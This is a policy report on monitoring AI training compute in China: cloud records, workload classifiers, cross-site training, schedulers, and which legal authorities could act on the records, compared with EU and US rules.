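Heim and colleagues looked at what cloud companies already know about their customers, drawing on six interviews with providers and on published privacy policies. Providers generally cannot see a customer's code or data, but they have several other kinds of information:

| Record | What a provider can learn | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Lease or bill | Chip model, number of cards, start and end | Gives only the most the customer could have computed |
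| Power draw | When the cards are busy and how steady the load is | Does not rise in proportion to operations |
| Traffic between servers | Which servers are working on the same job | Describes the pattern of work, not its purpose |
| Traffic to the outside | Whether the servers are answering users | Some other jobs also exchange a lot of data |
| Counters on the chips | How intensively each card is working | Not every provider collects them |

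Each additional record narrows the estimate of how much computation a customer used. Suppose a customer leases 4,000 H100s for 80 days. The bill shows 7.68 million card-hours, which puts the maximum at 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, though no real job would reach it. At the usual 40 percent of peak performance, the estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the chip counters show an average of 30 percent, it falls to 8.2 × 10^24. If traffic between the servers shows two separate jobs of equal size, neither can have used more than about 4.1 × 10^24.

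The counters need to be read with care. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training runs that hold thousands of chips near their rated power for days or months, with utilisation often approaching 80 percent. That figure probably measures how busy the chips are, because the training runs above reached only 18 to 56 percent of peak speed. Using 80 percent in the formula could double the result.

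### How well classifiers recognise training

Workload classification means telling training from other work. Heim and colleagues cited software that identified AI jobs with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. They doubted it would do as well in a commercial data centre, where customers use more varied hardware and software than researchers do. They also thought a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each mistake led to a false report to a regulator.

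Researchers published three more demanding tests in 2026. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings every second from nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine chip models, using at most eight cards at a time. Without access to the customer's code or data, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It identified 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work as training.

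Counters are less reliable when the operator is under suspicion, because the operator controls the software that reads them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They took 930 five-second recordings, and their classifier could distinguish training, running a model, and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They tested it on models that were not in its training data, but only on that one chip.

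A probe on every chip would be impractical in a large data centre. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, instead analysed the power consumption of the whole site. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's consumption rises and falls regularly. Their method detected at least 96 percent of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, using a meter that takes two readings a second.

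The data were simulated, however, on the assumption that one job used 90 percent of the computing equipment's peak power. Detection would be harder at a rental site with 50 customers. Other machinery with a similar rhythm also sets off the detector. In all three studies, deliberate disguise made at least some training runs harder to recognise, though it usually made training slower or less effective.

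Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when training is rare. On a platform with 1,000 large leases, 20 of them for training, a classifier with Rahman and Tajdari's rates would flag all or nearly all of the 20, but also 30 of the other 980, so most of the flagged customers would not be training models. If the platform first set aside every lease too small to matter, the 30 false alarms might shrink to two or three, which could be resolved with a few phone calls.

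Heim and colleagues propose that the provider verify who the customer is, ask what the cluster is for, run a classifier to check the answer, and investigate if the result is inconclusive. The provider would need to do this only for customers with enough chips for a very large run.

Chinese platforms don't yet collect suitable data for the classifiers. Xiamen receives one utilisation reading an hour, while Rahman and Tajdari took 3,600 an hour. Hourly data would still be enough to tell many jobs apart, since a long training run keeps its cards busy day and night, while the load from user requests varies. The computing centre could also run the classifier on site and send the platform only the result. A bigger gap is that the two studies with real hardware used Nvidia chips, and the simulation doesn't establish how well the methods would work on Huawei's.

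Reinforcement learning may blur the distinction between training and running a model, which all these methods depend on. While the model is attempting tasks, the chips do much the same work as when they answer users. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. However the classifier labeled the job, a provider could still see that one customer had kept thousands of cards busy for months.

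### What token counts show about models in use

Oversight is harder once a model is in use, because the operator can move users' small requests between sites from one minute to the next. Harmful and harmless requests also run on the same chips, so switching off a cluster to stop one user would cut off thousands of others. The operator could often still serve that user from another site.

In total, though, running AI models takes a great deal of computing. China's daily use had passed 140 trillion tokens by the end of March 2026, according to National Data Administration figures that Global Times reported. A model of DeepSeek-V3's size would perform about 10^25 FLOP a day to process that many tokens, assuming two operations per active parameter per token, which is about three times what DeepSeek used for V3's main training stage. None of this daily computing counts towards the European or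 American threshold.

Sellers already count tokens for billing. If officials had these counts for each service and customer, they could see which models people use most, how fast a new one is spreading, and which companies account for most of the demand. Converting tokens into computing power is harder, because a token from a large model takes more operations than one from a small model.

Stored results also make it harder to estimate computing work from a bill. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's service could take in up to 9,213 tokens of input a second on each H800 chip. But 56.3 percent of those tokens repeated earlier text whose results the system had stored, so the chip processed only 4,026. If the seller bills for all 9,213, an estimate based on the bill would be more than twice the work done.

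Token counts are an even poorer guide to danger. A retailer might use 10 billion tokens to translate product descriptions, and a criminal might use 5 million to plan a break-in to a hospital's computers. The retailer's count would be 2,000 times higher. Token counts become more useful after specialists have tested a model and found a dangerous ability, because the counts can then show how widely people use that model and whether a restriction has reduced its use.

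Monitoring on the application side, one of the four data flows in the construction plan for the nodes, could also record a service's purpose, for example as a medical chatbot or a programming assistant. Subsidy records already show roughly what computing power is used for. According to United Daily News, officials in Hubei know from voucher applications that chip design, health care, research and animation are among the province's main uses. However, the label "programming assistant" would be the same whether the service helped write a payroll system or a computer virus.

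To tell those apart, someone has to examine the requests themselves. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use, and found that large commercial providers already had the basic technology for 15. But he rated none of the 20 adequate against a capable state that wanted to misuse a model it was running itself. He made the ratings himself, and a second person checked seven of them.

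Reading users' requests also invades their privacy far more than counting the cards in a training cluster does. Know-your-customer checks are harder for running models than for training them, because a provider that might have a dozen customers with 3,000 cards each can have millions of people and programs sending requests. A company can do much of this oversight itself, by testing its own model and watching for misuse, without sending individual conversations to a government platform.

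### Openly released models

Some developers, including DeepSeek with V3, publish their models' parameters, so anyone can download and run a copy. V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes when stored at one byte each, so they fit on a single server with eight H200 cards, which together have 1,128 gigabytes of memory. A company can rent such a server almost anywhere. Running all eight cards for a year at 40 percent utilisation performs about 10^23 FLOP, 1 percent of the European threshold. If the company owns the server, there may be no rental record or token bill.

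Modifying an open model can also take little computing power. DeepSeek used 5,000 card-hours for V3's final training stage, worth about $10,000 at the rent it assumed. Another company could use a similar amount to adapt the model to its own needs, and its lease would look like thousands of others. Casper and colleagues would not count the original training toward that company's total, since the model is free to everyone. But they point to a bill, vetoed by California's governor in 2024, that would have set a separate threshold for further development of a model already above the first.

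## How linking data centres changes who can train large models

A company that needs 3,250 H100s for three months has to find one owner with that many to spare. If a single training job could run across several owners' sites, the company could rent a smaller number from each. Companies could then train large models even when no single owner had enough chips available, and an overseer would have to look for training spread across several sites.

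The action plan calls for platforms that match computing supply with demand across owners, chip designs and regions by 2026, and for scheduling systems that can place computing tasks on 10,000 cards by the same year. It also calls for mixed-chip clusters of up to 100,000 cards to train models with one trillion to ten trillion parameters. For comparison, DeepSeek-V3 has 0.67 trillion. The plan doesn't specify whether such a cluster should span several sites.

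MIIT's *Computing Power Infrastructure Enhancement Challenge Campaign* (2025), a list of 22 technologies that the ministry invited companies to develop, is more specific. One target for 2026 is a pool that covers more than five computing hubs and more than three types of chip. Another is a platform that keeps training stable on 10,000 cards for at least 30 days, long enough for the 26-day run in the earlier example.

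### Links between chips, servers and sites

Chips that share a training job constantly need each other's results. How quickly they get them depends on where the other chips are:

| Link | Typical speed | Who shares it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between chips in a server | 900 gigabytes a second (Nvidia's H100) | Nobody, each chip has its own | About a microsecond |
| Between servers in a building | 400 gigabits a second, or 50 gigabytes | Often nobody, in large AI clusters | Several microseconds |
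| Between sites | 400 gigabits a second per line | Every chip at the site | 10 milliseconds over 2,000 km |

If 5,000 chips share one 400-gigabit line to another site, each gets 80 megabits a second, about the speed of ordinary home broadband.

Chinese companies and officials are working on all three levels. Manufacturers are extending the fastest links beyond single servers to form "supernodes". In July 2026 Huawei showed one with 1,024 Ascend cards that work like a single computer, according to *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (Yang Jie, 2026). To connect servers, the action plan promotes remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read another's memory without involving the other's main processor. Sugon built its own network of this kind for a 60,000-chip cluster in Zhengzhou, according to *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (ECNS, 2026). To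 connect sites, MIIT's guidelines of June 2026 call for a faster rollout of 400- and 800-gigabit backbone lines, Global Times reported.

### Why distance matters

The simplest way to train at two sites is to give each a full copy of the model and half of the data. At every step, each site computes a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to adjust each parameter. The sites have to average their gradients before starting the next step.

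For a model with one trillion parameters and 16 bits per number, the gradient takes up 2 terabytes. Sending it between sites over a 400-gigabit-per-second line takes 40 seconds. If the calculations for a training step take 10 seconds, the chips are idle 80 percent of the time. With a line of 1.6 terabits per second, the speed MIIT's list targets for a single wavelength of light, they would still be idle half the time. But if the sites exchange results only once every 100 steps, the 400-gigabit line adds 0.4 seconds per step, and idle time falls to about 4 percent.

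These figures assume the line delivers its full speed. In a translation by Ginger River Review, Liu Yunjie writes that on traditional networks, losing more than 0.5 percent of data packets halves transmission efficiency, and losing more than 1 percent reduces it almost to zero. Liu leads a national test network that reserves capacity for each user. At a demonstration in December 2025, engineers added 50 gigabits a second of competing traffic. An ordinary connection slowed from 42 gigabits a second to less than one, while the reserved channel stayed at about 50, according to Jin Feng (2025), in Science and Technology Daily's *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运*.

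### Training with fewer exchanges

When sites exchange results only every 100 steps, their copies of the model drift apart in between. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method for handling this, DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training):

1. Every site starts with the same parameters and trains alone for several hundred steps on its own share of the data.
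2. Each site calculates how far every parameter has moved.
3. The sites average these movements.
4. A second optimisation program applies the average as one large step, taking into account the direction of earlier rounds. Every site then continues from the result.

In the original DiLoCo experiments, eight groups of chips that exchanged results every 500 steps produced a model as good as one from ordinary training, though the largest model had only 400 million parameters. In 2025 Google researchers tested models of up to 10 billion parameters and found that the loss in quality grew with the number of sites but shrank as the models got larger. Another successor, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces while training continues and uses only 4 bits per number, which would cut a 2-terabyte exchange to half a terabyte.

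DiLoCo requires each site to hold a full copy of the model, so a small data centre may not have enough memory to take part. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model needs about 16 terabytes, the memory of 200 H100s, before counting any working data. A site with a few dozen GPUs could help train a much smaller model.

Several groups have used DiLoCo or related methods to train models over the internet. The American company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens in 2024, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. In 2025 Nous Research, another American company, started training a 40-billion-parameter model. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using machines whose owners could join and leave freely. That comes to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is eight times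 the compute of the 2024 run but 5 percent of the European threshold and a seventh of what DeepSeek-V3 took.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across data centres. Most of the chips only run the model to produce attempts at tasks, so they need an updated copy only occasionally and send back little more than text. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in 2025, with contributors in several countries.

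Large companies with their own fibre can train across sites on a much bigger scale than open networks can. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model in several data centres and synchronised them at every step. NVIDIA now promotes multi-site training to its customers on the grounds that one facility may not have enough power, cooling and space. So far, training across sites has mainly helped companies that already had enormous resources, while open networks remain well below the scale that regulators worry about.

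### The claim of 98 percent efficiency over 2,000 kilometres

Liu wrote in Qiushi that training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart could reach 98 percent of the efficiency of training at a single site. Ginger River Review's account of the article does not give the model size or the number of chips. Liu had already used the figure in Science and Technology Daily in December 2025, where he also mentioned a model with around 100 billion parameters and about 16 seconds per training step, but did not give the number of chips.

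The likely source is a white paper from Liu's own institution, Purple Mountain Laboratories. Zhou Jun, Sun Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书*, trained a model with 101 billion parameters over 2,000 kilometres of fibre. They used 24 of Nvidia's H20 chips, in three servers. Their results were:

| Setting | Seconds per step | Efficiency relative to one site |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 60.7 | 100% |
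| Two sites | 68.4 | 88.75% |
| Two sites, calculating while sending data | 64.4 | 94.26% |
| Two sites, larger batches of text | 214.8 (210.4 at one site) | 97.95% |
| Two sites, competing traffic on the line | 171.1 | 35% |
| Two sites, line limited to 0.4 gigabits a second | 185.3 | 33% |

The fourth result rounds to Liu's 98 percent, and the distance and approximate model size also match. However, none of the published runs took 16 seconds per step, so Liu may have meant another test that seems to be unpublished.

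The larger batches were a realistic size. They contained about 2.1 million tokens each, which is modest for a large model. When capacity on the line was reserved, competing traffic raised the time per step only from 68.4 to 70.2 seconds. The test's weakness is its small scale. At the speed of the 98 percent run, 24 H20s would need almost 49 years to process the 15 trillion tokens in the earlier training example.

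The test also avoided exchanging gradients between sites. Zhou and colleagues gave each site some of the model's layers, so the line carried only the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next and the corrections that come back. For a model of this width, those transfers are roughly 270 megabytes at a time instead of terabytes. But a larger run needs many such chains of cards working in parallel, and each adds traffic. According to the white paper, each chain needs tens of gigabits a second. Even at 10 gigabits a second per chain, 10,000 cards in chains of 24 would fill about ten 400-gigabit lines.

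China Telecom has tried distributed training at closer to a useful scale. It trained a 177-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs over 500 kilometres of fibre, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*. If those GPUs were as fast as H100s and ran for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, they would perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, almost as much as was used to train DeepSeek-V3.

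### Mixing different makers' chips

If a site full of Nvidia chips and one full of Chinese chips split a training job in half, the faster chips would wait for the slower ones, even if their software were compatible. Zhou and colleagues measured each chip's speed, memory and links and gave it a matching share of the model's layers. When they added four cards from the Chinese maker Iluvatar CoreX to their 24 Nvidia H20s, the time per step fell from 60.7 to 54.5 seconds, and output per card was 95 percent of the single-site figure.

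Other researchers are working on larger mixtures of chips. *H2* deals with training on more than 1,000 chips from several makers. *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training asynchronously across clusters with different hardware, so a fast cluster doesn't have to wait for a slow one at every step. Judging by their titles, neither paper covers anything near the action plan's 100,000 mixed cards, and the four Iluvatar cards are far fewer still.

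China's biggest clusters, meanwhile, are growing at single sites. In July 2026 Sugon completed a 100,000-card system in one building in Zhengzhou, with a machine room of just 2,000 square metres, according to Global Times' *Small build, massive computing* (2026).

### When link speed was itself the control

The United States once tried to limit AI training in China through the speed of the links between chips. From October 2022, exporters needed a licence to sell China any chip that reached both a limit on computing speed and a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on the total rate at which it exchanged data with other chips. The rule was meant to let China buy fast chips for ordinary uses but make it hard to combine thousands of them for training.

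Nvidia responded within weeks by reducing the link speed of its A100 from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. It left the computing speed unchanged and sold the result as the A800. The H800, a version of the H100 with links cut from 900 to 400, followed in 2023. Developers could partly make up for slower links by arranging the work so that less data had to move between chips, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3 on H800s.

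In October 2023 the Commerce Department replaced the bandwidth limit with limits based on a chip's total computing performance and its performance relative to its area, which applied to both the A800 and the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H100's speed in 16-bit calculations but the full 900 gigabytes a second between chips. The chips in the Purple Mountain test therefore had the fast links that the first rule was supposed to keep out of China.

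The bandwidth limit made large training runs more expensive but did not prevent them, and its single cut-off for link speed encouraged chipmakers to design chips that stayed just below it. One year is too short to show what a stricter limit might have done.

In a 2024 RAND report, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed a more selective limit called a "fixed set", a group of chips that can exchange data at full speed with each other but only slowly with any chip outside the group. A buyer could run models on such chips or train small ones, but couldn't join thousands of them into one fast cluster. The Commerce Department had asked for comments on this kind of technical solution when it changed its rule in 2023. No government appears to require such a limit today, and American legislators have turned to chips that can confirm their location.

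DiLoCo lets separate groups of chips train a model together over slow links, which makes it harder to design a rule that limits chips to a fixed set. A set of 256 H100s has about 20 terabytes of memory, enough for a full training copy of a trillion-parameter model, and several such sets could train together. Preventing this would require much smaller sets, which would make the chips less useful to honest customers.

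### When pooling hides a training run

Developers that can get enough chips at one site have little reason to pool chips across sites. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) says that training a basic large model takes a high-end cluster of 10,000 cards, while small and medium-sized centres can handle smaller models. China now has 52 centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026).

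Slower chips make it harder to train a large model at a single site. With the 300 × 10^12 FLOP/s cards from Xiamen's sample data at 30 percent utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would need about 143,000 cards, more than Sugon has in Zhengzhou. Newer Chinese chips are faster and would reduce that number, but a developer that can't get the best Nvidia chips still has more reason than an American competitor to combine sites, which is essentially Liu's case for pooling.

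Pooling would also weaken oversight that relies on spotting large sites. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100s and at least 32 megawatts, which is hard to overlook at one site. Split among 17 sites, it would use less than 2 megawatts at each, roughly the level at which Shanghai's energy inspections begin. With DiLoCo, the traffic between sites could also look unremarkable, because sending 2 terabytes every 500 steps, at 10 seconds a step, averages 3.2 gigabits a second.

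Nobody has shown that 17 sites can train a model of this size without a serious loss of quality. The developer would also need 17 leases, and staff at each site could see that their cards were busy around the clock for months. Splitting a run reduces the physical evidence at each site but creates more records and witnesses, which helps an overseer only if it can combine the information from different sites.

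### When a common scheduler exposes one

A common scheduler could bring them together automatically. In the Purple Mountain test, every request to the scheduler included the model's name and number of parameters, the number of chips, the batch size and how the work would be divided. An official could estimate the training compute from the number of parameters, the batch size and the number of steps completed, without guessing the chips' utilisation. (For a model like DeepSeek-V3, the official would need the number of active parameters.) Neither the national identifier nor Xiamen's daily report contains this information.

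Commercial schedulers may need less information. A product manager at China Mobile told People's Daily (2026) that a scheduler has to decide where to run a job based on its urgency, budget and the type of chip it needs. None of these reveals what the customer is training, and a customer could describe the job falsely. But a job can't run across several sites unless the scheduler has a record of which chips belong to it, so the customer would find it hard to hide the job's size.

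Someone could also use the scheduler to refuse or stop a job. Zhou and colleagues submitted a job without permission to use more than one owner's machines. No single cluster had the three free servers it needed, so the job stayed in the queue. Once they gave permission, the scheduler found a combination of two clusters. Their design also lets urgent jobs displace others. If a job loses its chips at one site, the scheduler sends a command to all the other sites to release theirs too, after saving the job's progress. They built this to share scarce chips, but an authorised official could use the same command to halt a training run at every site at once.

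Whether the record makes up for the lost visibility depends mostly on whether a developer needs the scheduler. A manufacturer that wants to adapt an open model to its own data probably does. Zhou and colleagues expect such a customer to use several dozen cards for about three days and not to care where they are. Fifty H100s running for three days perform about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, a two-thousandth of the European threshold. The scheduler would record such jobs very well, but they hardly matter for the oversight of large models.

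For the largest jobs, the white paper predicts the opposite. Developers of general-purpose models prefer a single building with identical chips, and use no more than three sites if they have to split the work. They sign contracts directly with the owners because they often understand the machines better than the seller does, and because a platform's standard service would slow their training. Such a developer could rent private lines from a telecoms operator and do its own scheduling. The operator would know which sites the lines connect, but not what the traffic is for.

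Pooling therefore weakens oversight when developers can combine sites under private contracts and nobody compares the leases. A common scheduler strengthens oversight when a developer can't assemble enough chips any other way, for instance because many owners each have only a few hundred free. The scheduler would then have to keep each job's description after the job ends, and platforms would have to share records of the customers they refuse, since a customer refused by one could otherwise apply to the next.

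## Who has the legal power to act on what is recorded

A common scheduler may be able to halt a training run at every site at once, but an official needs a legal basis to order this. In China, two sets of rules could provide one. The communications administrations enforce telecoms law, which applies to companies that sell computing power. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and content regulator, enforces the rules on generative AI, which apply to companies that offer models to the public. A company that trains a large model on its own chips and hasn't released it falls largely outside both.

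### Which sales of computing power need a licence

China licenses telecoms businesses by category. Rented computing power belongs with internet data centres, category B11, which includes "internet resource collaboration services", the official term for most of what the industry calls cloud computing. A legal guide on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, breaks the definition into four conditions:

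- The seller uses equipment and resources in a data centre.
- Customers reach them over the internet or another network, which can be a private line.
- Customers can draw on the capacity as needed, expand it or share it.
- The service provides data storage, or an environment for developing, deploying and running applications.

A business that meets all four conditions should get a licence before it starts selling. The Gansu company with 1,000 cards would probably meet them, since charging by the card-hour and queuing customers' jobs are typical signs of the third condition. Baker McKenzie's *Financial services authorizations licenses* similarly reports that the mainstream view in China is that even a private cloud generally counts as a regulated telecoms service if the provider runs it for several customers. Lawyers disagree on some details. Mondaq's *算力中心的MaaS服务合规进阶* puts cloud services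 in category B12, whereas Han Kun Law's *风起“云”涌，互联网数据中心（IDC）不可不说的“秘密”（一）* also treats them as part of the data-centre business.

A company that buys servers to train its own models ordinarily needs no licence, because it isn't selling a telecoms service. The same is true of a contractor that builds a cluster and hands control of it to the customer. But if a corporate group opens its cluster to outside research partners for a fee, regulators may decide that it is running a business. Mondaq also warns that some data centres take a risk by selling capacity as a "test", a "pilot" or "internal sharing" and applying for the licence later.

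The in-house exception suits a law meant to keep a market orderly and protect its customers. For AI oversight, it exempts the wrong companies, because those most likely to train the largest models are also the most likely to own their chips.

### Resellers and matching platforms

With GPUs scarce, many Chinese companies now buy computing power on behalf of others, resell it in packages or put their own brand on another company's platform. According to Mondaq, a regulator deciding whether such a company needs its own licence would look at who signs the contract, promises availability, controls accounts and scheduling, collects the money and responds to failures. A company that does all of this may count as a cloud service operator even if it owns no GPUs.

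A platform that only lists offers and matches buyers with sellers is closer to a broker if the two sides sign contracts and settle payments directly with each other. It may need a licence for information services, or for transaction processing if customers can complete deals on it. If the platform sells in its own name, sets the price and is responsible for availability, regulators would treat it as a reseller.

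These tests help an overseer more than their commercial purpose suggests. The company that sells to the developer should normally hold a licence, so a communications administration can question it. But neither the tests nor registration at a node depends on what the reseller's customers do with the chips.

### What a communications administration can order

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Administrative Measures on Telecommunications Business Permits* (2017) authorise the ministry and the provincial communications administrations to grant telecoms licences, and oblige licence holders to cooperate with supervision. A 2020 ministry notice on foreign-invested telecoms companies lists the usual tools of supervision: annual reports, market-monitoring data, random inspections and public lists of offenders. In opinions published in August 2024, the ministry also promoted remote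 supervision and the "regulatory interview", in which officials summon a company and press it to change its conduct. Inspectors have to be selective because 204,000 companies held some kind of telecoms licence in autumn 2026, according to IT之家's *工信部：我国已建成 5G 基站 525.4 万座，千兆光网 10G PON 端口达 3340 万个* (2026).

If a company sells without a licence, officials can confiscate its income, fine it and order it to correct the violation. In serious cases, they can shut the business until it complies. The Telecommunications Regulations set the fine at three to five times the illegal income. If the Gansu company rented out all its cards for 30 days without a licence, at 13 yuan per card-hour, it would take in about 9.4 million yuan. If officials treated all of that as illegal income, the fine would be between 28 and 47 million yuan.

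Such an order could end a customer's training run, but only as a side effect. It would also end a hospital's image analysis on neighbouring cards, and it would not affect a developer who rented from a licensed seller. The other grounds for action are no more closely related to AI risk. For example, the ministry's billing notice calls for routine monitoring of billing risks, so an official could act against a seller who overcharged for a dangerous training run, but not if the seller charged correctly.

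Article 6 of the Telecommunications Regulations is much broader. It forbids anyone to use telecoms networks to endanger national security, the public interest or other people's lawful rights. An official might argue that this covers using rented lines to train a model to attack power grids. But the article dates from 2000 and gives no test for when a model that nobody has used yet is dangerous enough to fall under it.

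Energy law covers some companies that telecoms law does not. According to Mondaq, provincial officials must review any planned data centre that will use the equivalent of at least 10,000 tonnes of standard coal a year, and the owner may not start building without their opinion. At the usual conversion rate for electricity, that is about 81 gigawatt-hours a year, or a constant 9.3 megawatts. The 10-megawatt site in the earlier training example would be just above the threshold, whoever owned the chips. Beijing already attaches conditions to these reviews, including a minimum share of renewable energy. But officials review the site before construction and on energy grounds, so they have no say over individual training runs later.

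### The separate rules for models

China's main rules for language models are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider needs a security assessment and has to file its algorithm. In practice, a company that trained or fine-tuned the model itself goes through a full filing with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), while one that only builds on a model already on file uses a shorter registration.

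According to Mondaq, a company making the full filing submits a self-assessment, a service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The filing does not include lease records or training compute. The CAC can also inspect providers and order them to suspend a service. But a company files before its public launch, when the model is usually finished and the training cluster is already being used for something else.

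The rules exclude research and internal use that don't involve a service to the public. They also exclude a model that a Chinese company offers only to customers abroad, as long as the service doesn't reach users in China. Mondaq found that local CAC offices disagree on whether a data centre in China has to register when it runs an already filed model without modifying it and sells access through an API.

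Two more recent documents deal with AI risk in general terms. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a new article on AI that commits the state to promoting computing infrastructure and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives no agency a new power to use that infrastructure for monitoring or supervision. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a technical committee published under the CAC's guidance in September 2025, discusses loss of human control and the misuse of AI to make weapons. It suggests grading risks by where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely it is used. The framework is guidance, so a company that ignores it doesn't break the law.

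### No visible route from the records to the model regulator

No published Chinese rule appears to provide for sending computing-power records to the CAC or to make a model's risk a ground for refusing a domestic customer. The construction plan describes no route from the national node to the CAC, and the action plan has no clause on refusing customers. The Interim Measures name MIIT among the agencies that supervise generative AI, and the ministry's 2024 opinions call in general terms for regulators to share information and cooperate on enforcement. A channel for sending these records to the CAC would therefore fit existing policy, but it would still have to be created.

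Export control comes closest to allowing a risk-based refusal. Chinese law treats some services to foreign customers as exports. Even if a service is not on the control list, the seller needs a permit if it knows, or should know, of a danger to national security. Mondaq reports that China's catalogue of restricted technologies does not separately list rented computing power or running models for customers, but warns that this catch-all rule could still apply. A Chinese cloud company might therefore need a permit before renting 5,000 cards to a suspicious customer abroad, but not if the same customer had an office in Shanghai.

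| Authority | What it can stop | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Communications administration | A seller's business | Missing licence or other breach of telecoms rules |
| Provincial energy reviewers | Construction of a data centre | Energy use |
| CAC | A generative AI service to the public | Breach of the rules on models and content |
| Export-control authorities | A service to a foreign customer | National security and similar risks |

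The Chinese government might still be able to act in an emergency. Officials can summon a company to an interview, and the state controls the three big telecoms operators. But informal pressure works only after somebody has noticed the run and decided that it matters, and no agency is responsible for doing either.

### How laws written for AI oversight differ

In Europe and the American states, legal duties depend on the model, so they are the same whether the developer rents or owns its chips.

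Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the training-compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large runs well in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But the Act governs access to the European market and largely exempts research and development before release, so the Commission can keep a model off the market but can't order a data centre to stop training it.

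The closest American equivalent to reporting by a Chinese node was a know-your-customer proposal that the US Commerce Department published in January 2024. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department could then have barred particular foreign customers, or customers from particular countries, from opening or keeping accounts. The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when the new administration revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting duty, and it appears not to have issued one since. The identity checks rest on a separate order from January 2021, so a future administration could revive them more easily than the reporting duty.

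China already has part of what that proposal would have introduced. Its 2022 law against telecoms and online fraud requires cloud providers to check their customers' real identities. This check covers the customer who signs the contract, who may be renting on behalf of someone else.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

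New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's law but allows 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois's SB 315 also requires large developers to undergo independent audits. An auditor who can see a developer's records and talk to its staff may learn much more about a model's risk than a cloud company can, but the auditor's independence matters as much here as it does for data-centre ratings.

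| Instrument | Who reports | Trigger | What the authority can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer | Threshold, or designation by the Commission | Release or continued availability in the EU |
| US know-your-customer proposal (not in force) | Cloud provider | Foreign customer training a large model with potential for cyberattacks | A foreign customer's access to American clouds |
| SB 53 (California) | Developer | Threshold, with revenue test for most duties | Nothing directly, only penalties |
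| RAISE Act (New York) | Developer | Model size and revenue | Nothing directly, only penalties |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Developer and its auditor | Status as a large developer | Nothing through the audit itself |

These laws depend heavily on the developer's honesty because they don't routinely require cloud providers to report large customers. A developer that understates its training compute may escape notice until an insider talks. China has the opposite weakness. Sellers' records there could be used to check a developer's account, but there is no such account to check.

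### The smallest useful addition

Interconnection platforms could take on an oversight function with five changes. They build on the systems that regional nodes already have to set up:

1. An end-user field. Every lease names the organisation that decides what the chips run, identified by its unified social credit code. Resellers pass on the code of their customer. A company that answers users' requests with its own model counts as the end user, so nobody has to record millions of individuals.
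2. A running total. The node adds up each end user's card-hours over 12 months, across sellers, and converts them to operations with the chip speeds in the compute identifiers. For this first screening it assumes a high utilisation of 60 percent.
3. A reporting trigger. The node creates a notice when the total, including leases already signed but not yet used, could reach 10^25 FLOP.
4. A channel to the model regulator. The notice goes to the CAC with the end user's name, the type and number of chips, the sites and the dates. It leaves out prices, contracts and data.
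5. A power to suspend. The communications administration can order the seller to save and pause the job for ten days, at the CAC's written request, if the end user refuses to explain the job or specialists find a serious and specific danger. A longer pause needs approval from a higher authority, and the customer can appeal.

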